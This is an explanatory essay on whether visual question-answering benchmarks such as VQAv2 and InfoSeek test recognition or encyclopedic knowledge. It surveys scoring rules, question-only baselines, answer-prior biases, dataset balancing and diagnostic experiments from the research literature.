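# Do visual question-answering benchmarks measure recognition more than knowledge? The evidence from VQAv2 and InfoSeek

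## What does a visual question test, and how can seeing be told apart from knowing?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Each example in a VQA dataset contains an image, a question and a reference answer. The system being tested receives the image and the question, and a scoring rule compares its answer with the reference. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and introduced the first large dataset for it, with three questions for each of about 205,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Most systems tested today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

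*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) lists recognising objects, counting them and classifying their attributes among the sub-problems of visual question answering, and puts datasets that require outside knowledge in a separate category. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a mixture. They contrasted "What color is the cat?", which may need only low-level vision, with "What sound does the pictured animal make?", which also needs a little everyday knowledge. A single accuracy score on such a mixture doesn't show whether a model failed at seeing or at knowing. The cause of the failure determines whether to improve the model's vision or to give it more training text or a search tool.

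### One church, four questions

In *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced InfoSeek, a dataset of questions about specific landmarks, animals and objects. They introduced it with the example of a photograph of Dominus Flevit, a small Catholic church in Jerusalem.

Answering "What colour is the door?" takes visual recognition, which means working out from the pixels what the image shows. The recognition is coarse because a model only has to find a door and tell brown from green, without needing the name of the church.

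Answering "On which day is it busiest?" requires recognizing a coarse category, church, and having the commonsense knowledge that people go to church on Sundays. Chen and colleagues point out that the building type is enough to answer a question like this, so it doesn't matter which church it is.

Answering "Who designed it?" (Antonio Barluzzi) takes more than general knowledge about churches. A model first needs entity recognition, which means naming the specific thing in the picture, usually by matching it to a Wikipedia entry. It then needs encyclopedic knowledge, a specific fact about that entity that the image does not show and most people would have to look up.

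The boundaries between these categories are blurry. When Agrawal and colleagues asked ten people per question whether it required common sense, at least three said yes for 47% of the questions, but six or more said yes for only 18%. Entity recognition also involves some knowledge. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a painting of two bearded men, which a model can identify once it notices a pair of keys, the traditional attribute of Saint Peter. Connecting the keys with Peter takes knowledge as well as sight. The usual, sensible convention is to count everything up to the entity's name as recognition and everything after it as knowledge.

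The question "Where was the designer born?" requires the model to get from the church to Barluzzi and then from Barluzzi to Rome. Each fact that a model looks up or recalls after identifying the entity is a hop, so the designer question has one hop and the birthplace question has two. Min and colleagues also count recognition as a hop, which gives the designer question two. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *M³-VQA*, count the items in the chain of evidence behind an answer, including facts that a model can look up independently. A question that compares the origins of two cat breeds therefore has more hops, even though no fact depends on another.

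### Scoring an answer

People who agree about a picture still word their answers differently, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question, from ten people, and defined

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1),

where n is the number of people who gave exactly the model's answer. Say seven people call the church door "brown", two say "dark brown" and one says "wood". A model scores 1 for "brown", 2/3 for "dark brown", 1/3 for "wood" and 0 for "green". (The full calculation averages the score over every group of nine people out of the ten, which turns 2/3 into 0.6 and 1/3 into 0.3.)

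Before comparing answers, the scoring procedure lowercases the text, converts numbers to digits and removes punctuation and articles. It does not merge synonyms, so "joyful" scores zero if everyone else wrote "happy". Partly for this reason, people looking at the photographs scored only 83.3% against one another, so a perfect score is not a realistic human benchmark. The procedure works well for one-word answers, which make up 89% of the original dataset. VQAv2, a later and better-balanced version of that dataset, kept the same procedure.

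The scoring rule cannot show why an answer is wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *VisualSimpleQA* that the cause may be inaccurate recognition, missing knowledge or both. For example, a model scores zero whether it answers "I don't know which church this is" or "I don't know who designed it".

### Three diagnostic tests

Researchers tell seeing apart from knowing by removing the image, giving the model the entity's name, or giving it the evidence that contains the answer, and then measuring how its score changes.

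**Removing the image** gives the question-only baseline. If the score barely falls, answering the questions did not require the pictures. One reason can be a language prior, which is a statistical link between a question's wording and its usual answer. For example, a model that answers "red" whenever someone asks about a fire hydrant will often be right. People have such priors too. Agrawal and colleagues found that people scored 40.8% from the questions alone.

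The size of the baseline depends heavily on how the experimenter runs the test. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on six widely used image and video benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. On three of those benchmarks, they also told one model, GPT-5.1, that the image was missing and asked it to guess. It scored lower than when they left the image out without comment, so asking a model to guess probably understates how much it can answer from the text alone. Training can also raise the baseline. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. On two benchmarks with template-based questions, this raised the score without images by 17.9 and 13.1 points, because the trained model used regularities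 that an untrained one had missed.

Lucky guesses have the opposite effect. As a blind control, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual tasks with the images and other media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts, about what chance predicts for questions with two possible answers. A single blind run would therefore have overstated how many tasks the model could reliably solve without the media.

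Even a careful baseline without the image supports only limited conclusions. A high score could come from a language prior, real knowledge or test questions that were in the training data. A low score shows that the image matters, but not whether the model needs it to see a detail, such as the colour of a door, or to identify something, such as a particular church.

**Supplying the entity's name** does the recognition for the model, for example by changing "Who designed this building?" to "Who designed Dominus Flevit Church?" If the model answers correctly only after this change, it had the fact but could not retrieve it from the image. Min and colleagues ran this test on four recent models using ViQuAE, a dataset of questions about named entities. The models had misidentified the entity in 76.3% of the wrong answers, and replacing the image with the correct name fixed 84.9% of those cases.

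Not every such gain points to a failure of recognition. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, first checked whether a model recognised the entity by requiring a "yes" to the true name and a "no" to three decoys. For 13% to 21% of all questions, depending on the model and dataset, the model passed this check but answered correctly only when the question named the entity. In those cases the model could confirm what it saw but did not connect it to the fact. Vo and colleagues caution that a model may pass the yes/no check with only a rough idea of the entity, and that rewording a question may not cleanly separate a fact the model lacks from one it fails to recall.

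A small gain from giving a model the entity's name is just as easy to misread, because a name helps only when the missing fact is the kind that text records. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VC-VQA, a benchmark in which some answers appear only in a different photograph of the same entity, such as what a person wore at a particular event. Names improved performance by about 1% on those questions, compared with about 39% on questions about the entities in the input image. The models lacked visual detail on the first group of questions, but someone who saw only the 1% gain might conclude that they lacked textual facts.

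**Supplying the evidence** goes further by giving the model the sentence or picture that contains the answer, such as a line from an article naming Barluzzi as the architect. Any remaining error comes from reading, reasoning or a faulty reference answer. On VC-VQA, the best model reached 57.1% unaided, and accuracy passed 90% when the evidence was supplied, so most of the difficulty lay in obtaining the right information.

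Evidence usually reveals both the entity and the fact, so this test alone cannot show which of them the model was missing. Evidence can also remove steps that the question was meant to test. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), GPT-4o scored highest overall when it had both the correct images and the correct texts, but it did better with the images alone on some types of question, where the reasoning is meant to end at an image. The paper attributes this to an "oracle shortcut", in which the image revealed an entity that the model was supposed to work out through earlier steps. It is safer to run the tests in sequence and compare the model's score when given the name with its score when given the evidence.

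### A small model of the score

Some arithmetic ties the tests together. Let r be the chance that a model recognises the entity, k the chance that it answers correctly once it has done so, and g the chance that it answers correctly anyway, through a prior, a coarse visual clue or luck. Its accuracy is then

a = r·k + (1 − r)·g.

Here are two benchmarks with invented numbers and the same overall score.

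| | r | k | g | a | Gain in a if r rises by 0.1 | Gain in a if k rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| Benchmark B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.035 | 0.080 |

A benchmark is weighted toward recognition when its score moves more with r than with k. Benchmark A is weighted toward recognition and benchmark B toward knowledge, although a leaderboard would show 38% for both. A small increase in r raises the score by k − g per unit, and a small increase in k raises it by r per unit, so recognition matters more whenever k − g is larger than r. The weighting therefore depends on both the benchmark and the model. As models get better at recognising things, r rises and the score on the same questions depends more on knowledge.

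The diagnostic tests give rough values for the unknowns. Naming the entity sets r to 1, so the score is near k, and removing the image gives a score of roughly g. Rearranging the formula gives r = (a − g) / (k − g), or 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40 for benchmark A. Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, relative degradation. They subtract the score on the image questions from the score on text-only questions that name what the image shows, then divide by the text-only score. If g were zero, the result would equal 1 − r.

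Both estimates are rough. A model that cannot name the church can still see pale stone and dry hills, and Chen and colleagues note that visual clues like these can be enough to answer geographical questions. The true g can therefore be higher than the question-only baseline. It can also be lower, if the model mistakes the church for another one and answers about that instead. The entities that models fail to recognise are probably the obscure ones, whose facts they are also less likely to know. If so, a named-entity score averaged over all questions understates k for the entities a model does recognise, which makes the estimate of r too high.

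### Two senses of the claim

"Benchmarks measure recognition more than knowledge" can be a claim about what the questions ask for. One can check it by reading the questions and counting how many are like the door question and how many are like the architect question.

The claim that a benchmark measures recognition more than knowledge can also be about what separates good models from bad ones, and the answer may then be different. Suppose every question in benchmark A asks for an architect, so that by content it tests only knowledge. Two models both answer correctly 80% of the time when they recognise the building (k = 0.80) and 10% of the time when they don't (g = 0.10), but one recognises 40% of the buildings and the other 70%. They score 38% and 59%, and the whole gap of 21 points comes from recognition. If the obscure churches were replaced with buildings that every model recognises,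 such as the Eiffel Tower, the ranking would depend on which models know the architects.

Settling the claim about rankings requires experiments on models, not just reading the questions. The results can also become outdated, because a gap that came from recognition in 2023 may come from something else in 2026, even if the dataset hasn't changed.

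## What do the questions in VQAv2 ask for?

Several research groups have sampled VQAv2's questions and counted the abilities they require. One group found that about 18% of the questions need more than perception, while another labelled 77% as needing "commonsense knowledge". Most of the gap comes from how the groups defined their categories.

### Where the pictures, questions and answers came from

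Goyal, Khot and colleagues (*Making the V in VQA Matter*, 2016) built VQAv2 from the 2015 dataset by keeping its questions and giving most of them a second, similar photograph with a different answer. Studies of the 2015 questions therefore describe VQAv2 fairly well too. The enlarged dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs (443,000 for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing) on about 200,000 photographs. Each pair has ten answers, as in the 2015 dataset.

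The photographs in VQAv2 come from COCO, a collection made for research on object recognition. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, describe how COCO's makers searched Google, Bing and Flickr for complex scenes containing at least one of 80 common kinds of object that a four-year-old could easily recognise. Famous buildings and rare species appear only by chance.

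Crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, wrote the questions while looking at the photographs. Agrawal and colleagues told them to stump a "smart robot" that could already name objects and scenes and recognise colours, textures and facial expressions. The question also had to be one that "any human can easily answer while looking at the scene in the image". The first instruction was meant to discourage simple recognition questions, but the second ruled out specialist facts, such as the architect of Dominus Flevit, which hardly anyone knows. The workers still asked about colours, and 9% of the questions open with "What color".

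People seem to tend to ask about what they can see in everyday photographs. For *OK-VQA*, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers COCO photographs and a similar robot story, and told them to write questions that required outside knowledge. The researchers then filtered the 86,700 questions by hand and kept the 34,921 (40%) that did require it.

In VQAv2's training set, 38% of the questions have yes/no answers, 13% have a number and 49% have something else, usually a word or two. Many answers repeat. In the 2015 dataset, the 1,000 most common answers covered 83% of all answers. The ten most common were "yes", "no", the numbers 1 to 4, and the colours white, red, blue and green.

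This repetition let developers turn an open-ended task into multiple choice. The systems that Goyal and colleagues tested in 2016 picked from the 1,000 or 3,000 most frequent answers, and a list of 3,129 later became common. Alibaba's system, described in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), still used that list for its main part. The method works only if most questions have common answers like "brown" rather than rare ones like "Antonio Barluzzi". Alibaba's system came close to the human score, which a system confined to 3,129 answers could not have done if VQAv2 contained many encyclopedic questions. Today's vision-language models write their answers freely instead of choosing from a list, but the questions are the same.

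### How old must someone be to answer?

For each of 10,000 of the original questions, Agrawal and colleagues asked ten people which age group was the youngest that could answer it correctly. The responses were toddler (3–4) 15.3%, younger child (5–8) 39.7%, older child (9–12) 28.4%, teenager (13–17) 11.2% and adult 5.5%. Respondents judged that a toddler could answer "What color is the shoe?" and a younger child could answer "What sport is being played?", but that "What government document is needed to partake in this activity?" would take an adult.

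Marino and colleagues calculated from these judgments that people aged ten or younger could answer more than 78% of the questions, and concluded that the vast majority need very little background knowledge. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of methods and datasets, reports that 5.5% of the questions need "adult-level common sense" and that none need the kind of knowledge found in a knowledge base. A few do, such as the question about the government document and another that asks how many calories are in a pizza, but such questions are rare.

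Age is an imperfect stand-in for knowledge. Nobody tested any children, and Agrawal and colleagues caution that the ranking of question types is more reliable than the ages. Some questions were placed in the adult group because they require a trained eye. "Is this a Flemish bricklaying pattern?" and "What is the make and model of this vehicle?" both ask about what is visible in the image. If recognition includes naming what is seen, these are hard recognition questions, so even the 5.5% of questions in the adult group are not all about facts missing from the image.

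### How much common sense?

On average, 31% of the voters on a question said it needs common sense, a figure that Agrawal and colleagues call the "degree of commonsense". The share of questions that need common sense is a separate figure, the 47% or 18% given earlier, depending on whether three or six of the ten voters have to agree.

*FVQA* (2016), which introduced a dataset of questions, each with a supporting fact, leads with the 47% to argue that a large portion of visual questions need commonsense knowledge from outside the image. A threshold of three votes is too low for that argument, and the 18%, which requires six, is safer. Even for questions that begin with "What color", 13% of the votes were for common sense, although few of these questions take more than looking. If voters said yes by accident at that rate, independently of one another, three or more of the ten would say yes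 on about 13% of questions, but six or more would do so on fewer than one in a thousand.

The votes also differed a lot between types of question. These are the figures for some common and some revealing openings in the 2015 dataset:

| Question opens with | Share of all questions | Average age judged necessary | Votes for common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | 10.3% | 7.7 | 16% |
| What color | 9.0% | 6.6 | 13% |
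| Is this | 8.3% | 10.1 | 45% |
| Is there | 3.6% | 8.3 | 20% |
| What kind | 2.5% | 10.6 | 40% |
| Why | 1.2% | 11.2 | 74% |
| Who | 0.8% | 9.5 | 44% |
| What brand | 0.4% | 12.5 | 41% |

Colour and counting questions alone make up almost a fifth of the dataset. "Why", "who" and "what brand" questions together make up 2.3%. Most of the questions that require everyday knowledge are probably plainer-looking ones, such as those that open with "Is this".

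### Sorting the questions by skill

*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) argues for sorting questions by the ability they require instead of their wording. In its example, "Is this a banana?" and "Is this a healthy food?" start the same way and both have yes/no answers, but only the second requires knowing something about food. "Perception" questions ask about existence, physical properties, spatial relationships, simple activities, counts or visible text. "Reasoning" questions combine perception with prior knowledge or logic, as in "Is this a home or a hotel?"

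Rules that recognised typical perception questions by their wording left 18% of the dataset as probable reasoning questions. At least two out of three crowd workers agreed with that label for 89% of these questions. The true share of reasoning questions is probably higher, because some rules were too broad. One excluded every question starting with "What is the", and a few of those must need knowledge.

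Selvaraju and colleagues also ran an experiment that indicates what sort of knowledge the reasoning questions require. Workers broke each one down into perception questions. For "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", one of these was "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" Other workers then received the perception questions with their answers, but no picture. In 89% of cases at least two out of three could answer the original question, compared with 52% when they had neither the picture nor the perception questions. Once somebody had described the relevant part of the image, ordinary people could supply the rest. (The researchers had already dropped questions whose answers people disagreed about, which left 13% of the dataset and probably made the task easier.)

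Pythia, a leading model of 2018, scored 69.6% on the reasoning questions and 65.0% overall, so the need for everyday knowledge did not obviously lower its accuracy. However, when Pythia answered a reasoning question correctly, it got an accompanying perception question wrong 28% of the time. For example, it might call the bananas in an image ripe and also call them green. A correct answer to a question that calls for knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the model used that knowledge.

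Zeng and colleagues studied only the visual skills that questions require. They had five crowd workers label each of 27,263 questions with the skills needed to answer it. Of these questions, 5,034 came from VQAv2 and the rest from VizWiz, a dataset of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken with their phones.

| Skill needed | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 97.9% | 93.3% |
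| Colour recognition | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Counting | 16.6% | 1.5% |
| Text recognition | 5.7% | 45.3% |
| Object recognition and none of the others | 61.9% | 32.3% |

The 97.9% does not show how many questions also require knowledge, because all the available labels were visual. For example, Zeng and colleagues list "A person with what kind of job would ride in this vehicle?" among the object recognition questions, though answering it also requires knowing about jobs. The sample also included extra questions with numerical answers, which probably inflates the figure for counting. The study does establish that nearly every question requires recognising some object, and that most require no other visual skill.

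The comparison with VizWiz also shows that this recognition is often easy. About 26% of VizWiz questions are versions of "What is this?" The people who wrote VQAv2's questions could see the picture, so they tended to name the object in the question, as in "Is there celery?" or "Are these trains moving?" The model then has to find or check something the question has already named, and it seldom has to identify a particular train or building.

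*Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists ten skills, based on earlier studies and on labels for 400 random questions. Nine of them are recognising colours, other attributes, subcategories, actions and scenes, counting, judging positions, reading text and making comparisons. The tenth is commonsense knowledge, with the examples "Is the sun going down?" and "Is this in America?" Encyclopedic knowledge is not on the list. The paper reports only one percentage, about 6% for comparison and text reading together, so it shows what kinds of question VQAv2 contains but not how common most of them are. It also notes that answering a question most often takes a single skill.

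### Does Alibaba's 77% contradict all this?

Yan and colleagues labeled 1,000 random validation questions with the abilities they require, and commonsense knowledge was required far more often than any other. A question could have several labels, so the counts add up to more than 1,000. The scores compare Alibaba's system with people.

| Category | What it covers | Questions | System | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
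| Commonsense knowledge | Colours, weather, food, furniture and other everyday matters | 767 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| Relational reasoning | Positions and comparisons | 159 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Object counting | Number of objects | 103 | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| Textual recognition | Signs, adverts and other writing | 74 | 52.0 | 76.6 |
| Visual recognition | Specialist identification, such as animal breeds and furniture styles | 70 | 68.1 | 59.8 |
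| Clock reading | Time on a clock | 7 | 86.0 | 60.7 |

In Yan and colleagues' classification, "visual recognition" accounts for only 7% of VQAv2 questions, but they reserve that label for cases that take expertise, like telling one breed of dog from another. They put colours under commonsense knowledge, so "What colour is the door?" would belong there. On the definitions used here, both are recognition, one coarse and one fine, so the 7% figure is weaker evidence than it appears against the view that VQAv2 is mainly about recognition.

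Knowing the word "brown" is knowledge too, but if we count it, every visual question tests knowledge and we can't compare recognition with knowledge.

The objection is partly right. Yan and colleagues' commonsense examples include inferring from a flag and Big Ben that a photograph shows England, and from the rice and the dishes that a meal is Chinese. These inferences require facts that are not in the image. The paper does not break down the 767 questions, but the votes that Agrawal and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate. Under a lenient threshold of three votes out of ten, about 474 questions in 1,000 need common sense. Even if all of those were among the 767, nearly 300 of the 767 would be questions that at most two people in ten thought needed common sense. With a majority threshold, the number rises to almost 590.

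Probably a fifth of VQAv2's questions, and possibly somewhat more, require commonsense knowledge as well as recognition. Two quite different methods, majority voting and Selvaraju and colleagues' rules, both gave 18%, although the exact match is partly luck. In the content of its questions, then, VQAv2 tests recognition far more than commonsense knowledge, and it hardly tests encyclopedic knowledge.

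### When did machines reach the human score?

The model that won the 2016 VQA challenge scored 59% on VQAv2's validation questions after it was trained on VQAv2. In November 2021, Yan and colleagues reported that Alibaba's system, AliceMind-MMU, scored 81.26% on the test questions, compared with 80.83% for people. It was the first system to pass the human score.

The system's lead came entirely from the "other" answers, where it scored 72.7% and people scored 68.0%. People were slightly ahead on yes/no questions (95.5% to 93.6%) and well ahead on numbers (81.3% to 72.0%). The lack of credit for synonyms also lowers people's scores most on "other" answers. A system trained on hundreds of thousands of questions can learn which word people usually use, so some of its lead probably came from predicting how people phrase things.

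The core of Yan and colleagues' system was a set of 46 models that voted on each answer, which scored 80.05% on the development test. Adding a module for reading text raised the score to 81.00%, and another for reading clocks raised it to 81.27%. They had found these weak spots by grouping the questions on which a base model was least confident. About 42% of these questions involved reading words or numbers, 12% counting and 10% clocks. The remaining 36.5% were a mixed group, with examples like "What is the cat sitting on?" No group of questions about outside facts emerged, though the mixed group may contain some.

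In 2021, the last gains at the top of the leaderboard came from reading text in the pictures. Part of the improvement arose because the core models could only choose from a list of 3,129 answers. The words on a shirt or a shop sign are often missing from that list, so the models could not have given them as answers however accurately they recognized them.

Researchers still use VQAv2 in 2026, often to check whether reducing the computation a model needs has weakened its visual perception. A vision-language model turns an image into hundreds or thousands of small units called visual tokens, and discarding some of them saves computation. *Moving Beyond Diversity* (2026) removes between 78% and 94% of the tokens and measures the remaining accuracy on VQAv2 and several other benchmarks. *Who Speaks for the Pruned?* (2026) treats VQAv2 as a broad test of whether enough visual evidence remains,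 and *SlimVLM* (2026), which also removes parts of the model itself, describes it as a test of visual perception. For expert-level reasoning, *OccamToken* (2026) uses a different benchmark, MMMU. These choices fit the question counts, which suggest that VQAv2 mainly tests recognition. VQAv2 remains useful for these experiments even though the best systems passed the human score five years ago, because the experiments compare a model with a reduced version of itself.

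## Can VQAv2 be answered without looking at the image?

VQAv2's questions are mostly about what a photograph shows, but a model can answer some of them without the photograph. In 2016, a model given only the questions scored 43%, while the best model given both the questions and the images scored 59%. The question-only model relied on language priors, which are patterns in which answers usually go with which questions. These priors were even stronger in the 2015 dataset, and VQAv2 was designed to weaken them.

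### How the wording gives answers away

Goyal and colleagues found that in the 2015 dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that start with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87% on those questions.

The answer is so often "yes" because of how people wrote the questions. Someone who can see the photograph rarely asks "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" when there isn't one, so the answer to questions that start with "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time.

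Priors like these also made it hard to tell good models from bad ones. In the 2016 VQA challenge, the top four entries' scores were within 0.15 points of one another on yes/no questions but varied by 7 points on questions with "other" answers. Goyal and colleagues suspected that very different models were learning the same priors and so getting the same yes/no scores.

### Giving each question a second photograph

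Their remedy was to find, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. They did this in three steps:

1. They ran every photograph through an image-recognition network and used the network's internal description of each one to find its 24 nearest neighbours.
2. A crowd worker saw the 24 neighbours, the question and the original answer, and picked a photograph for which the question made sense but the answer was different. ("What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman.) For a brown church door, the worker might pick a similar building with a green one.
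3. Ten new workers answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became its reference answer.

Workers found a partner photograph for about 479,000 questions and selected "not possible" for the remaining 135,000 (roughly 22% of the total). In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers' most common answer was still the original one, either because people disagreed or because the worker who picked the photograph had made a mistake.

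Evening out the answers across the whole dataset, for example by making "yes" and "no" equally common, would have been simpler but wouldn't have stopped models from answering without the image. Suppose a dataset has two questions, each asked about two images. The answer to "Is there a clock?" is "yes" for both of its images, and the answer to "Is the man standing?" is "no" for both of its images. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. Half of all the answers are "yes", so the overall distribution, P(A), has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers. But the distribution of answers given the question, P(A|Q), has an entropy of 0 bits because the answer to each question never varies, so a model can get every answer right from the questions alone.

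Now swap one of the clock images for a similar room without a clock, and one image of the seated man for one in which he stands. P(A) is the same as before, but the entropy of P(A|Q), which is

H(A|Q) = −Σ P(q) Σ P(a|q) log₂ P(a|q),

has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Nobody can now expect to beat 50% without looking.

In the real dataset, balancing raised the average entropy of the answers by 56%. Goyal and colleagues calculated this for groups of questions with the same opening words, such as "what sport", so their measure is coarser than the one in the example. Among answers to "what sport" questions, baseball became slightly more common than tennis, and the shares of sports such as frisbee and skiing grew.

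### What balancing did to the scores

Goyal and colleagues then tested several models on both datasets. MCB, the model with images in this table, had won the 2016 challenge.

| Training data | Test data | Always "yes" | Question-only model | MCB, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 dataset | 2015 dataset | 27.4 | 48.2 | 60.4 |
| 2015 dataset | VQAv2 | 24.0 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| VQAv2, cut to the 2015 size | VQAv2 | 24.0 | 41.5 | 56.1 |
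| VQAv2, full size | VQAv2 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 59.1 |

The question-only model scored 7 points lower on VQAv2 than on the 2015 dataset. Retraining it on the same amount of balanced data barely helped, and it recovered to 43.0% only when the training set was doubled. MCB, which also uses the image, gained more from both changes. Its lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points on the 2015 dataset to 16 on VQAv2, so the image contributed more to accuracy after balancing.

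MCB had also relied on the priors. When it was tested on VQAv2 without retraining, its score on yes/no questions fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. Another model of the time, trained on the 2015 dataset, gave the same answer to both photographs for 60% of the pairs and got both right for only 13.5%. After training on balanced data, it still got both right for only 17.7%.

Balancing weakened the priors without removing them. On VQAv2's test questions, the question-only model scored 67.0% on yes/no answers, 31.6% on numbers and 27.4% on everything else. Always answering "yes" scores 61.2% on the yes/no questions, which means that much of the model's overall score didn't require understanding even the question. Given how many questions have no partner and how many pairs share an answer, a better guesser that knew the most common answer to every question could score up to about 60% overall, ignoring partial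 credit.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020) still described VQAv2 as strongly biased in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*. They worked mainly on VQA-CP v2, which regroups VQAv2's questions so that the usual answers differ between the training and test sets. A model that memorises priors in training therefore does badly in the test. Zhu and colleagues also paired each question with a random image, and trained their model to be less confident in the original answer when the image was random. This raised the best score on VQA-CP v2 from 49.5% to 57.6%, which suggests that much of the problem lay in habits models learned from their training data.

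The share of a VQAv2 score that a model could get without the image has fallen since 2016, even though the questions are the same. The question-only model scored 44.3% on the test questions, which was 71% of MCB's score but is only 54% of the 81.26% that Alibaba's system reached in 2021. This share depends as much on how well the model with the image can see as on the benchmark.

### Does a good blind score mean that a benchmark tests knowledge?

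A model that gets 43% on VQAv2 from text alone need not be using knowledge about the world, so its score doesn't show that VQAv2 tests textual knowledge to that extent. The model may be relying on patterns in the dataset, such as "The answer to a 'How many' question is usually 2." An encyclopedia wouldn't contain that pattern, and knowing it doesn't help with counting.

A model given only the questions scored 48.2% on the 2015 VQA dataset, while people who couldn't see the pictures scored 40.8%. People know far more about the world than that model did, but they hadn't studied hundreds of thousands of the dataset's answers.

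More recently, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It's hard to believe the model knew more medicine than they did. Asadi and colleagues attributed its success to hidden cues in the questions and regularities in the benchmark.

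Some blind answers do come from knowledge. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave people multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks without the images. They counted a question as answerable from text if at least three out of five people got it right. One such question asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map highlighting Wyoming. The map is redundant, but the question tests a fact. Another asks which object has a green blanket on its back: a bicycle, a car, a horse or a building. People could get that one right because only a horse is likely to wear a blanket.

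Whether people or models can answer a question blind and whether it requires knowledge are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Easy to guess without the image | Hard to guess without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no encyclopedic knowledge | "Do you see a …?" | "What colour is the door?" |
| Needs encyclopedic knowledge | The capital of Wyoming, with a map | "Who designed this church?" |

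The church question is the most important of these for knowledge benchmarks. It requires a more obscure fact than the Wyoming question, but its question-only score is very low because "this church" doesn't identify the church. A question-only score, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether a benchmark tests knowledge.

The question "What color is the banana?" is about the banana in the photograph, which could be green, and anyone could answer it by looking. A model that answers "yellow" without the image is arguably using real knowledge, since bananas usually are yellow, but it uses that knowledge in place of the image.

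Finding the source of a high blind score requires a further test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* separates shortcuts based on knowledge from statistical ones, which exploit regularities in the benchmark itself. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about indoor videos, more than half the counting answers are "2", much like the "How many" questions of 2015. In CV-Bench, "books" is the right answer to 60 of the 64 questions that ask whether books or another object is closer. A text-only model trained on part of each benchmark learns patterns like these.

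On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level exam questions, the same training made little difference: the score fell by 0.7 points on the paper's main measure and rose by 5.4 on plain accuracy. Yet GPT-4o, without any such training, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Blind scores also rose with the size of the language model on MMMU, but not on VSI-Bench. The paper concludes that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from what models learned in their original training. That is probably right, although a model that had seen the test questions in training would produce a similar pattern.

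### Did balancing make VQAv2 more visual?

Balancing may have favoured recognition in the choice of questions as well as in the scores. Workers typically failed to find a partner image either because the object in question was so small that none of the 24 similar photographs contained it, or because a different answer was very rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. People can know the answer to this second kind of question in advance, and the procedure made such questions less prominent.

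VQAv2 kept the unpaired questions, since its total of 1.1 million image-question pairs adds up only if they are included. They appear once while the other questions appear twice, so their share fell from 22% to about 12%.

Questions about facts that hold for a whole category were probably affected most. The number of calories in a pizza hardly changes from one photograph of a pizza to the next, so it would be difficult to find a second photograph that gives the question a different answer. Other questions that require knowledge are easy to pair. A different building usually has a different architect, and "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" has one answer for a yellow banana and another for a green one. A model needs to know what ripe bananas look like to answer for either photograph, but it can only match each answer to the right photograph by looking at the colour.

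By majority vote, 18% of the 2015 questions need common sense. These questions would make up about 10% of VQAv2 if none of them had been paired, and about 20% if all of them had. The true share must lie in between, and it is probably not far from 18%, since workers paired most questions. Balancing made VQAv2 more visual mainly by making blind guesses less likely to be right, and only slightly, if at all, by reducing the share of questions that need knowledge.

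### Do current benchmarks need their images?

Blind tests later became a way to filter questions for new benchmarks. MMStar discarded candidate questions that language models could answer without the image, and people then reviewed the rest. MMMU-Pro began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models got right.

To see how well such benchmarks hold up, one has to allow for guessing, since a model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measure the share of the above-chance score that remains without the image:

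share kept = (blind score − chance) / (score with image − chance).

They applied this to the multiple-choice questions in several benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from 2025.

| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Blind ÷ with image | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 85% | 66% |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 82% | 62% |
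| MathVista | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 71% | 46% |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 83% | 27% |
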